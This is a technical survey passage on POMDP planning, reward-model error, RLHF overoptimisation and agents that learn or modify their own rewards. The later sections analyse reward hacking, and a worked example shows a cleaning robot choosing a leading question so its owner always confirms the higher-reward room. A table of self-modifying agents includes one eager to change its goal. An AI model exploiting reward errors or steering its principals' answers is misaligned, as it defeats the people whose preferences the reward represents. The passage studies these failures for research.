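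A planner can reduce this error by applying the real belief recursion for d steps before using QMDP values. Suppose the sensor is 95 per cent accurate, and ignore the slow changes in the context. With d = 1, sensing is worth 0.9 × (0.95 + 9) = 8.96 and guessing is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.05, so the agent still guesses. With d = 2, sensing is worth 8.91 and guessing 8.65, because the planner now counts two later guesses that benefit from the report. The table gives the average reward per step that Tan and Xu computed for each depth, with later steps discounted.

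| Planner | Sensor 65% accurate | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP (d = 0) or d = 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| d = 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.793 |
| d = 3 | 0.500 | 0.641 | 0.717 | 0.794 |
| Optimal policy | 0.565 | 0.643 | 0.722 | 0.798 |

A weaker sensor takes more steps to pay for itself, so the planner has to look further ahead before it senses at all.

Tan and Xu define Ξ as the most that an agent at any belief could gain by seeing the state before choosing its next action, assuming full information afterwards. They prove that with d steps of real lookahead the value is wrong by at most γ^(d+1) Ξ/(1 − γ). In the tiger problem with γ = 0.9, Ξ is 11, so guaranteeing an error below 1 takes 44 steps of lookahead.

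QMDP can be optimal even when uncertainty about the state never disappears. Tan and Xu show this for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where the best action depends only on the mean of the belief.

### From wrong values to lost return

Approximate values reduce the agent's return only if they change its actions. In 1994, Satinder Singh and Richard Yee bounded this loss at 2γε/(1 − γ) for an agent that looks one step ahead using values that are wrong by at most ε. The first section gave this bound for value tables.

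Suppose the agent prefers an action to the optimal one. It knows the immediate rewards, so the mistake can come only from its estimates of future value. These can be too high by at most ε for the chosen action and too low by at most ε for the optimal one. Both errors are discounted once, so the choice loses at most 2γε. If the agent makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

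A small example reaches this limit. A robot in a hallway can leave and stay outside for a reward of 0 per step, or wait in the hallway for a reward of −1.8 per step. With γ = 0.9, the true value of both places is 0. Suppose the robot's estimates are each wrong by 1, with +1 for the hallway and −1 for outside. Waiting then appears to be worth −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9, and so does leaving. If the robot breaks ties in favour of waiting, it waits forever and loses 18 in discounted reward, which equals the limit of 2 × 0.9 × 1/0.1.

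The loss is often much smaller than the bound. QMDP values in the tiger problem are wrong by up to about 82 at γ = 0.9, so the bound allows a loss of about 1,480, which is more than any policy could lose. An agent that looks one step ahead and then relies on these values waits for a lead of three reports instead of two, and its value from the starting belief is about 6.4, compared with the optimal 8.5. Plain QMDP finds the optimal policy without lookahead. More lookahead is guaranteed to tighten the error bound, but some added steps may not improve the policy.

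### Monte Carlo search over histories

Point-based planners and QMDP need the transition probabilities, and both go through the hidden states one by one. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, needs only a simulator that produces a next state, an observation and a reward. It plans for the agent's current belief, using a search tree whose nodes are histories of actions and observations.

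The agent represents its belief by a collection of particles, each a guess at the hidden state. POMCP starts each simulation from a randomly chosen particle and moves down the tree. At each node, it favors actions with a high average return so far and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. When the simulation leaves the tree, POMCP adds a node and completes the run with a simple default policy. It then updates the averages along the path. After many simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average. The simulated states that match the observation it receives become the particles for its next belief.

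The filter and the search share the same simulations, and neither has to list all the states. Silver and Veness used POMCP on a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶. If the beliefs are correct, POMCP's value estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, but this does not guarantee a good action after a fixed number of simulations.

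### Problems with informative observations

Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi's 2022 paper *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* identifies a large class of problems that avoid the worst case. The main condition is that clearly different beliefs must give clearly different observation probabilities. For example, an agent that believes the tiger is on the left with probability p expects to hear it there with probability 0.15 + 0.7p, so if two beliefs differ by 0.5, their predictions differ by 0.35. The full tiger problem would meet the condition if opening a door gave the agent some evidence about where the tiger went next.

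Under this condition, new observations gradually correct a wrong initial belief, so the agent can compute its belief from a short window of recent actions and observations. The window's length grows only logarithmically with the problem's size and the required accuracy, which keeps the number of possible windows manageable in theory.

Golowich and colleagues' algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, roughly n^(log n) for a problem of size n. For n = 1,000 this is about 10³⁰ steps, while 2ⁿ would be about 10³⁰¹. They place no condition on the transitions, and they show that a substantially faster algorithm would contradict a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

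Their 2023 paper *Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Systems via Filter Stability* extends the approach to unknown models. Tan and Xu point out that the amount of data it needs is also quasipolynomial. Other algorithms need only a polynomial amount of data, but assume that another method can solve the planning problem.

### PF-MCTQ

Tan and Xu combine learning, filtering and planning in one algorithm, called PF-MCTQ. It works as follows:

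1. The agent fits a model of the transitions and observations to all its data by maximum likelihood. It refits the model at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps it fixed in between.
2. It tracks its belief with J particles. After each action it moves every particle according to the model, weights it by the probability of the actual observation, and draws J new particles in proportion to the weights.
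3. For each possible first action, it runs N simulations of d steps from randomly chosen particles. Later actions in each simulation are random.
4. It groups the simulated states by history and gives each group at depth d its QMDP value. It then works backwards, taking the best action at each node.
5. It takes the action with the highest resulting value, apart from occasional random actions that keep its data varied.

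The main theorem bounds the total regret over T steps, where the regret at each step is the optimal value of the current belief minus the value of the agent's policy. The bound has separate terms for learning, particles, simulations and QMDP values. The learning term grows as T^(3/4), so the average loss per step from learning goes to zero. The other three terms grow in proportion to T, so more experience alone does not reduce their average per step. To reduce it, the agent has to use more particles, more simulations or a deeper search.

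Tan and Xu tested the rates on a modified tiger problem with γ = 0.8 and rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1. They measured each source of error separately and used the true model in every test except the learning test.

| Source of error | Change in the test | Measured error | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | J from 8 to 512 | 0.144 to 0.012 | J^(−0.59) |
| Simulations | N from 4 to 512 | 0.171 to 0.015 | N^(−0.50) |
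| QMDP values | d from 0 to 12 | 0.314 to 0.0216 | × 0.80 per level |

The simulation and QMDP rates matched the theory. The particle error fell much faster than the theorem guarantees. The theorem's formula gives an exponent of only about 0.027 for this problem, so halving the guaranteed error would take more than 100 billion times as many particles. The total error from learning grew as T^0.57, which is also slower than the bound allows.

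#### Why a deeper search can do worse

Each extra level of search multiplies the QMDP error by γ, but it also spreads the same N simulations over more histories. With |A| actions and M possible observations, the simulation term in the bound grows by a factor of roughly γ√(|A|M) per level. For the modified tiger problem this factor is 0.8 × √6 = 1.96, so each extra level requires nearly four times as many simulations to keep the term constant. With N fixed, the bound first falls and then rises as the search depth d increases.

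The sensing problem shows the same pattern in practice. With 256 simulations per action, the average return was 5.04 at d = 0, 5.06 at d = 1, 6.37 at d = 2 and 5.69 at d = 3. The optimal policy scored 7.45. With 1,024 simulations per action, the return at d = 2 rose to 7.30. POMCP scored 5.47 and 5.52 at its two budgets. The larger budget was half the number of simulator calls PF-MCTQ needed to reach 7.30. These averages come from three sets of 40 episodes, so small differences mean little.

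Using POMCP's rule for choosing actions inside the tree raised PF-MCTQ's return at d = 2 from 6.37 to 6.96, with 256 simulations per action. The theorem does not cover this version, because its proof requires that earlier simulations not influence which actions later ones try.

#### The mixing assumptions

The theorem assumes that every action, from every state, has some minimum probability of moving the system to a state drawn from one common distribution. This mixing makes old errors in the belief fade. The theorem also assumes that the probability of every observation stays within fixed positive limits in every state, so no observation can rule a state out.

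The original tiger problem fails the mixing condition because listening never moves the tiger. In the modified version, each time the agent listens, the tiger has a 5 per cent chance of being placed behind a random door. Tan and Xu acknowledge that in hard problems the constants in the bound can be exponential in the effective planning horizon, so the theorem does not contradict the hardness results.

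The particle filter can also fail when an observation is too informative. Suppose an item is in one of 32 boxes, and the observation reveals which one. If no particle places the item in that box, every particle gets a weight of zero. This happens in 77.6 per cent of cases with 8 particles and 1.7 per cent with 128. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, can miss the problem. If each wrong box instead has the same tiny positive probability of producing the observation, then when every particle is wrong, they all get equal weights and the effective sample size is at its maximum.

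Of the test problems, only the modified tiger problem satisfies all the assumptions. On simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, the agent used d = 0, so those results do not test the theorem's claims about deeper search. On a four-legged robot with hidden positions, the original configuration learned quickly but later collapsed to an average return of −396. After a correction that made policy updates ten times less frequent, the average was 893 over three runs, compared with 599 for the better of two recurrent methods that learn without a model. Tan and Xu selected the correction using one run of the same task, which may favour their method in this comparison.

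#### The reward is given

PF-MCTQ learns the transition and observation probabilities, which both depend on an unknown parameter θ, but its theory assumes that the reward function is known and does not depend on θ. The regret bound therefore applies to the return under the given reward, even if that reward is wrong.

One of the tests, HeartSteps, comes close to a problem with an unknown reward. It simulates an app that encourages people to walk. The reward is the user's commitment to being active, which the agent cannot see and has to infer from indirect signals. But this commitment is a hidden state, and the rule that turns it into a reward is fixed in advance. PF-MCTQ usually improved on the baseline but did worse than a method designed for the simulation's linear structure.

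In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) learn an explicit POMDP from a record of random actions and observations. Their method can also learn a table of rewards by treating rewards as observations, or a designer can specify a new reward afterward. But they construct two POMDPs that differ in their transitions between states that look alike, yet give the same probability to every sequence of observations, whatever the agent does. No record of actions and observations, however long, can distinguish the two. If a designer later adds a reward that differs between those states, the two models can lead to different plans.

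## A reward model with low average error that yields a bad policy

When nobody can write down the reward, the agent has to learn it from data and plan with the estimate. The resulting policy can lose more true return if the estimate is accurate only on average than if it is accurate everywhere.

### When the error is small everywhere

Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned reward, and J(π, R) the expected return of policy π under R. Suppose R̂ differs from R by at most ε for every state and action. The discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so replacing one reward with the other changes any policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ). If π* is the best policy for R and π̂ is the best policy for R̂, then:

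1. J(π*, R) ≤ J(π*, R̂) + ε/(1 − γ), by replacing R with R̂.
2. J(π*, R̂) ≤ J(π̂, R̂), because no policy beats π̂ under R̂.
3. J(π̂, R̂) ≤ J(π̂, R) + ε/(1 − γ), by changing back.

Together these give the regret bound J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ). If the planner falls short of the optimum under the learned reward by δ, the bound rises by δ.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so the agent loses at most 2 per cent of that range. The percentage is the same for any discount factor, because the bound and the range both grow as 1/(1 − γ). But in a particular problem, the returns of different policies may span much less than the full range. If the best policy earns 61 and the worst earns 59, even the worst policy satisfies a bound of 2.

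The bound can also be exact. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between two actions with true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and the model assigns 0.50 to both. Because the actions tie under the model, the planner may choose the worse one forever, which lowers its return by 0.02 × 100 = 2.

### When the error is small only on average

A designer can rarely check the learned reward for every state and action. She can measure its average error on data like the training data, but this is a much weaker test.

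A planner must choose once between two actions, a and b. Action a has a true reward of 0.9, which the reward model predicts correctly. Action b has a true reward of 0, but the model predicts 1, and b makes up 0.1 per cent of the data. The average error is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The planner chooses b because its predicted reward is higher, giving a regret of 0.9. If the error had been at most 0.001 for both actions, the regret could not have exceeded 0.002.

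The average error and the regret weight the same mistake differently. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the policy's state-action frequency, the discounted expected number of times it takes that action in that state. The error in a policy's predicted return therefore depends on how often the policy encounters each reward error. A low average error on the data ensures an accurate prediction for the policy that produced the data. But the optimised policy may mostly visit state-action pairs that the data policy rarely visited, a change known as distribution shift.

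Planning over many steps can make the shift larger. Suppose the model overrates a state that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, and the agent can reach that state in ten steps and stay there. The recursion passes the inflated value back to every state that can lead to it. At γ = 0.99, the steps from the tenth onward account for 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of the total discount weight, so the optimised policy can spend that share of its discounted time in the overrated state.

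Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this combination of low average error and high regret an error-regret mismatch. They ask which data distributions rule it out.

### Which data guarantee low regret

Fluri and colleagues measure the average error as a fraction of the range of true rewards. They rescale regret so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. A data distribution D is safe for an error ε and a regret L if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. A single reward function that violates this condition makes D unsafe, however unlikely a learning algorithm is to produce it.

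Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong begins with a positive result. If D gives every state and action a positive probability, then for any L above 0 there is some ε small enough to make D safe. As the average error shrinks, the error at each state and action must shrink too, until the learned and true rewards agree on which policies are good. A sufficient condition is:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · min D(s, a) · L

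Here the range of J is the difference between the best and worst policies' returns, and min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. The rarest pair matters because an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/D(s, a) at a single pair.

In the two-action example, the factor 1 − γ drops out because there is only one decision. The formula then rules out b, the worst policy, if the average error is below about 0.00064. The exact threshold is 0.0009, since a model has to overrate b by 0.9 before b ties with a. The formula's threshold is lower by a factor of √2, and Fluri and colleagues prove that their formula is tight up to that factor. The actual error of 0.001 is slightly above the exact threshold.

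The condition soon becomes impractical as the number of state-action pairs grows. With a million pairs, the rarest one has a probability of at most one in a million. Even if the data cover all pairs equally and the range of returns is as large as it can be, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00000007 of the reward range.

If the permitted average error ε is fixed in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and the states and actions it uses have a total probability below ε in the data. The learned reward can then equal the highest true reward wherever this policy goes and be correct everywhere else. Its average error stays below ε because it is wrong on so little of the data, but the bad policy appears to earn the maximum reward at every step, so no policy looks better.

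Collecting different data does not always help. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are more than 100 bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same state. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one has less than 1 per cent, and every data distribution is unsafe. Fluri's summary gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as in different languages or with an emoji in place of every space. A reward model may penalise the common styles correctly and still overrate a rare one, and adding examples of that style leaves the others rare.

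Fluri and colleagues also show that, for planning without a penalty, a data distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. In the two-action example, 0.9 times the share of a and 0.9 times the share of b must each exceed the permitted average error. With an error of 0.001, b would need more than 0.11 per cent of the data instead of 0.1 per cent. In larger problems, the inequalities depend on the true reward and the transition probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know both cannot compute the inequalities.

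### Penalties for leaving the data policy

A common remedy is to discourage the optimised policy from moving far from the data. Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Researchers usually treat generating a response as a single decision, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action.

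The penalty is a weight λ times the KL divergence from the data policy π₀ to the new policy π:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all responses y. It is 0 if the policies are identical and large if the new policy often gives responses that were rare under the old policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the standard solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(R̂(y)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

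In the two-action example, the old odds of b against a are 0.001 to 0.999, and the penalised policy multiplies them by exp(0.1/λ). With λ = 0.02, the factor is about 148, which gives b a probability of 13 per cent and a regret of 0.12. With λ = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, which gives b a probability of 96 per cent and a regret of 0.86. Halving λ turns a limited loss into an almost total one, and the loss can't be detected from the learned reward, which rises in both cases.

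A larger penalty weight reduces the damage but also blocks improvements, because the penalty depends on how rare a response is, regardless of whether it is good or bad. If b's true reward were 1, the policy with λ = 0.02 would still choose b only 13 per cent of the time.

Fluri and colleagues prove two results about such penalties. The positive one again requires data that cover everything. If the data policy is not already the best policy for the true reward minus the penalty, a small enough average error guarantees that the optimised policy has less regret, but only compared with the data policy. In the example, this happens once b's learned reward falls below 0.9, because the optimised policy then takes b less often than the data policy does.

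A data distribution is unsafe if the worst policy's states and actions have a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C) in it, where C depends on the problem, the penalty and the regret level L. A penalty can therefore make the set of bad cases smaller without removing it. For RLHF, the data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response with a low enough probability under the data policy. Fluri and colleagues expect this to hold for real language models, which give most possible responses a tiny probability.

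The two-action example shows why the penalty gives little protection against reward errors on rare responses. If b has probability q in the data, its learned reward has to exceed a's by about λ log(1/q) for the policy to choose b half the time. With λ = 0.02, the required excess is 0.14 when q = 0.001 and only 0.28 when q is one in a million. Between those two values of q, b's contribution to the average error falls almost in proportion to q, from about 0.001 to about 0.000001, so a harmful error is easier to miss when the response is rarer.

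But this argument works only if the learned reward can exceed 1. If the designer caps it at 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million response rises to only about 0.015 per cent at λ = 0.02. Fluri and colleagues' definition of safety sets no cap, so a cap and a penalty together give more protection than the general theorem suggests, although they also limit how likely rare good responses can become.

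It also matters that the penalty compares the new policy with the data policy. An entropy bonus only rewards randomness, so with a weight of 0.02 it would give b a probability of 99.3 per cent, however rare b was under the data policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the two approaches on language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable and close to the original model, while training with an entropy bonus was fragile, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely.

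### Reward that rises and then falls

In the two-action example, optimisation does harm from the start. Real reward models are usually accurate on many common responses, so optimisation helps at first. Adding a third action, c, shows this pattern. Suppose a has a reward of 0.5 and makes up 89.9 per cent of the data, c has a reward of 0.9 and makes up 10 per cent, and the model has learned both rewards correctly. As before, b has a true reward of 0, a learned reward of 1 and makes up 0.1 per cent of the data.

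| KL weight λ | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Data policy | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first the policy moves from a to c, which raises the true reward. Once it has mostly moved away from a, it can raise the learned reward further mainly by moving from c to b, which lowers the true reward. Researchers call this fall overoptimisation.

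Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

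They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed two formulas:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

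The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. A KL penalty during PPO made the gold score settle earlier but did not measurably improve it at a given distance from the original policy. The penalty worked much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

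If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in proxy score would come from the noise, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. The fall in gold reward therefore means that the errors have some other structure, such as a few rare responses with very inflated scores.

Leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

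### How far the data allow optimisation to go

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues derive one for a simplified problem. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the data policy is at most:

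σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Both terms reflect how far the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean, which is roughly σ√(2 log m). M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. The agent has no information about the others, so it can at most choose the best of the responses compared. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K responses.

The KL budget should therefore grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget gives up possible gains, and a larger one lets the policy exploit errors in the proxy. The data limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. With p = 1, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raises the limit by 37 per cent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

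Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Within this range of data, the highest gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 per cent, a difference too small to choose between them. The square-root formula fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise had changed about a third of the labels.

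The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train new policies. They also used the gold reward to find the best stopping point, which a developer cannot do when the true reward is unknown. The logarithmic rule assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward. If annotators see only part of what the agent did, additional comparisons may contain the same mistake.

### What accuracy predicts

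Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the labels. Accuracy has the same weakness as average error. In the two-action example, if annotators compared pairs drawn at random from the data, only 0.2 per cent would contain both a and b.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the optimised policy. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which acted as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the achievable improvement that its policy reached.

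Reward model accuracy and policy quality had a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounted for about 57 per cent of the variation in policy quality under best-of-n and 41 per cent under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could therefore produce policies of quite different quality. Testing accuracy on responses from the model being optimised did not reliably improve the prediction. For PPO, testing how well the reward model separated very good responses from middling ones helped more, probably because PPO moves the policy towards responses near the top of the ranking.

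In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between best-of-16 selection and PPO. Across 113 reward models, scores on their accuracy benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the results of choosing the best of 16 responses. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores partly predicted poor results, but models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

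Best-of-n is easier to predict because it stays close to the data. Choosing the best of 16 can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 16. In the two-action example, the probability of b would rise from 0.1 to 1.6 per cent, for a regret of only 0.014. With n = 1,000, it would reach 63 per cent. PPO has no such fixed limit, so its results depend more on errors that the benchmark rarely tests.

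Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can train a policy extremely slowly, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. If the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy usually produces, the learning algorithm has almost no signal to follow. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises this minimum time tenfold. In some of their experiments, a less accurate proxy with more varied scores trained a better policy than the true reward did. In such cases, the policy that maximizes the more accurate reward may be excellent, but the algorithm does not reach it in the time available.

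Studies from 2026 examine language models that act as reward models and give verdicts in words. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the trained policy was only 0.37 on one benchmark. A stricter score that also checked the reasoning behind the verdict had a correlation of 0.95. However, the models' accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 per cent, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

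Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases in which training with the more accurate judge produced the worse policy. They trained story-writing models with judges that reason before giving a verdict and with judges that answer immediately. At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of human stories. But the policies trained with the judges that answer immediately reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

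With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the immediate-answer judge peaked at a rating of 961. The policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. An untrained reasoning judge was much less accurate, but its policy was rated 542 by then. Partly trained reasoning judges could also produce better policies than later, more accurate versions.

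This is evidence that a judge with higher accuracy on fixed data can yield a worse policy, but it does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model was an immediate-answer judge, so it may have favoured judges of the same kind once the policies began to write unusual stories. It agreed with readers' votes on only 79 per cent of human-written pairs, and a smaller follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive.

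### Whether the worst case is typical

An obvious objection to Fluri and colleagues' theorems is that they allow the learned reward to be wrong in the most damaging way possible, whereas a real learning algorithm need not make its errors where a bad policy can exploit them. Fluri accepts this point in the summary, noting that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice come from error-regret mismatch.

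The objection is partly right, but optimisation makes damaging errors more likely to matter. The reward model's errors may be random, but the planner searches for high learned rewards, so it tends to choose responses that the model overrates. The outcome depends on how large the rare errors are.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how reward errors affect policies with a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed, so that very large ones are extremely rare, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward while earning no more true reward than the original model.

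For example, if the chance of an error larger than t is e^(−t), an error that occurs once in a million responses has a size of about 14. If the chance is 1/t², an equally rare error has a size of 1,000. A policy could then raise the probability of a response with that error to 1 per cent and gain 10 in learned reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. The other 99 per cent of its behaviour would stay the same, so its true reward would hardly improve.

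Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This supports the objection, although they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy tails. Malik and colleagues' results also support it, since PPO gave good policies with a wide range of reasonably accurate reward models. Wen and colleagues found almost no fall in gold reward with one of their gold models, but a clear fall for nearly every proxy with another. Together with the declines that Gao, Raychev and their colleagues measured, this suggests that overoptimisation is common but that its size varies greatly between reward models.

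These experiments provide much less evidence about rare failures, because they mostly measure average quality on ordinary prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 and gets a reward of 0 instead of 0.9 on it. Its average reward falls by only 0.00009, which none of these studies would detect. Fluri and colleagues suggest that error-regret mismatch may help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. Researchers would have to test that by searching for prompts and responses that the training data barely cover.

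## An agent that learns its reward while it acts

The reward models in the previous section stayed fixed once planning began. A household robot may instead keep learning what its owner wants while it works, so its reward estimate can change partway through a plan. The designer must decide which estimate to use when evaluating the later steps. This choice matters most when the robot's actions influence its later estimates.

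### Three ways to value later steps

Let h be the history of actions and observations, r̂ₕ the reward estimate that the agent holds after h, and hao the history after one more action a and observation o. E is the average over possible observations. The designer can choose between three recursions:

- Today's estimate: V(h) = maxₐ [ r̂_today(s, a) + γ E V(hao) ]
- Later estimates: V(h) = maxₐ [ r̂ₕ(s, a) + γ E V(hao) ]
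- Fixed prior: V(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(θ) r(s, a, θ) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

An agent that plans with today's estimate scores every step of the plan with the same reward function, while an agent that plans with later estimates scores each step at the value it would assign on reaching that step. The fixed-prior recursion is the Bayes-adaptive recursion from the section on hidden state. In that recursion, the true reward depends on a hidden constant θ, and Bayes' rule updates the belief b to b′.

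Suppose a cleaning robot has time for one room. Its owner wants either the kitchen or the workshop cleaned, with equal probability. The robot receives a reward of 10 for cleaning the kitchen if she wants the kitchen, 4 for cleaning the workshop if she wants the workshop, and nothing for cleaning the wrong room. It can start work immediately or first ask a question, which reduces its total reward by 1. It can ask an open question, which she answers honestly, or a leading question about whether she would like the kitchen done, to which she always says yes. The robot's learning rule treats every answer as a true report of what she wants. There is no discounting.

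| First action | Today's estimate | Later estimates | Fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Open question | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Leading question | 4 | 9 | 4 |

If the robot scores plans by today's estimate, the kitchen is worth 5 on average and the workshop 2. Every plan then ends in the kitchen and a question only adds a cost, so the robot starts work without asking. If it scores plans by its later estimates, it chooses the leading question, because afterwards it will be certain that the kitchen is worth 10. If it uses a fixed prior and a correct model of the owner's answers, it recognises that she would say yes in either case. The kitchen is still worth 5 on average, so the leading question is worth 4 after its cost. The robot therefore chooses the open question, which leads to a reward of 10 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 7 before the cost.

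The fixed-prior column also gives each action's true expected return when the robot follows the answer it gets. A robot that plans with later estimates expects a return of 9 but earns 4 on average.

Planning with today's estimate has another defect, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. The robot plans to clean the kitchen whatever it hears. But if the owner mentions she wants the workshop done, the robot will update its estimate and clean the workshop, so it has evaluated a plan it will not follow.

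The formulas for later estimates and for a fixed prior look almost the same, since both use the estimate at the time of each step, but they differ in how that estimate can change. Under Bayes' rule with a correct model, the next belief equals the current belief on average. The open question meets this condition because it moves the probability of "kitchen" from 0.5 to either 1 or 0 with equal chances. The leading question violates it because it always moves the probability from 0.5 to 1.

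In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that learns its values in roughly this way. The agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, which assign a value to a whole history, and updates that distribution as it acts. As the essay *Value learners & wireheading* describes the rule, the agent weights each possible future by its probability and judges it by the distribution over utility functions that would hold in that future:

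value of a = Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h)

An agent that learns its reward while it acts can follow either of the last two recursions. The leading question is worth 4 if P(U | h) is a Bayesian posterior about a fixed fact, and 9 if it is a rule that trusts every answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) gives conditions under which an agent is motivated to steer its own value updates, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that has no such motivation.

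### Agents that can change their own goals

An agent might also be able to rewrite its goal directly, for example by editing its own code. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues model this by giving every action two parts, a move in the world and a choice of utility function for the next step. The utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. They compare three ways to define the value of a plan.

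| Value definition | Utility function for later steps | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will then have | Either | Eager |
| Ignorant | Today's | Today's | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Today's | The one it will then have | Opposed |

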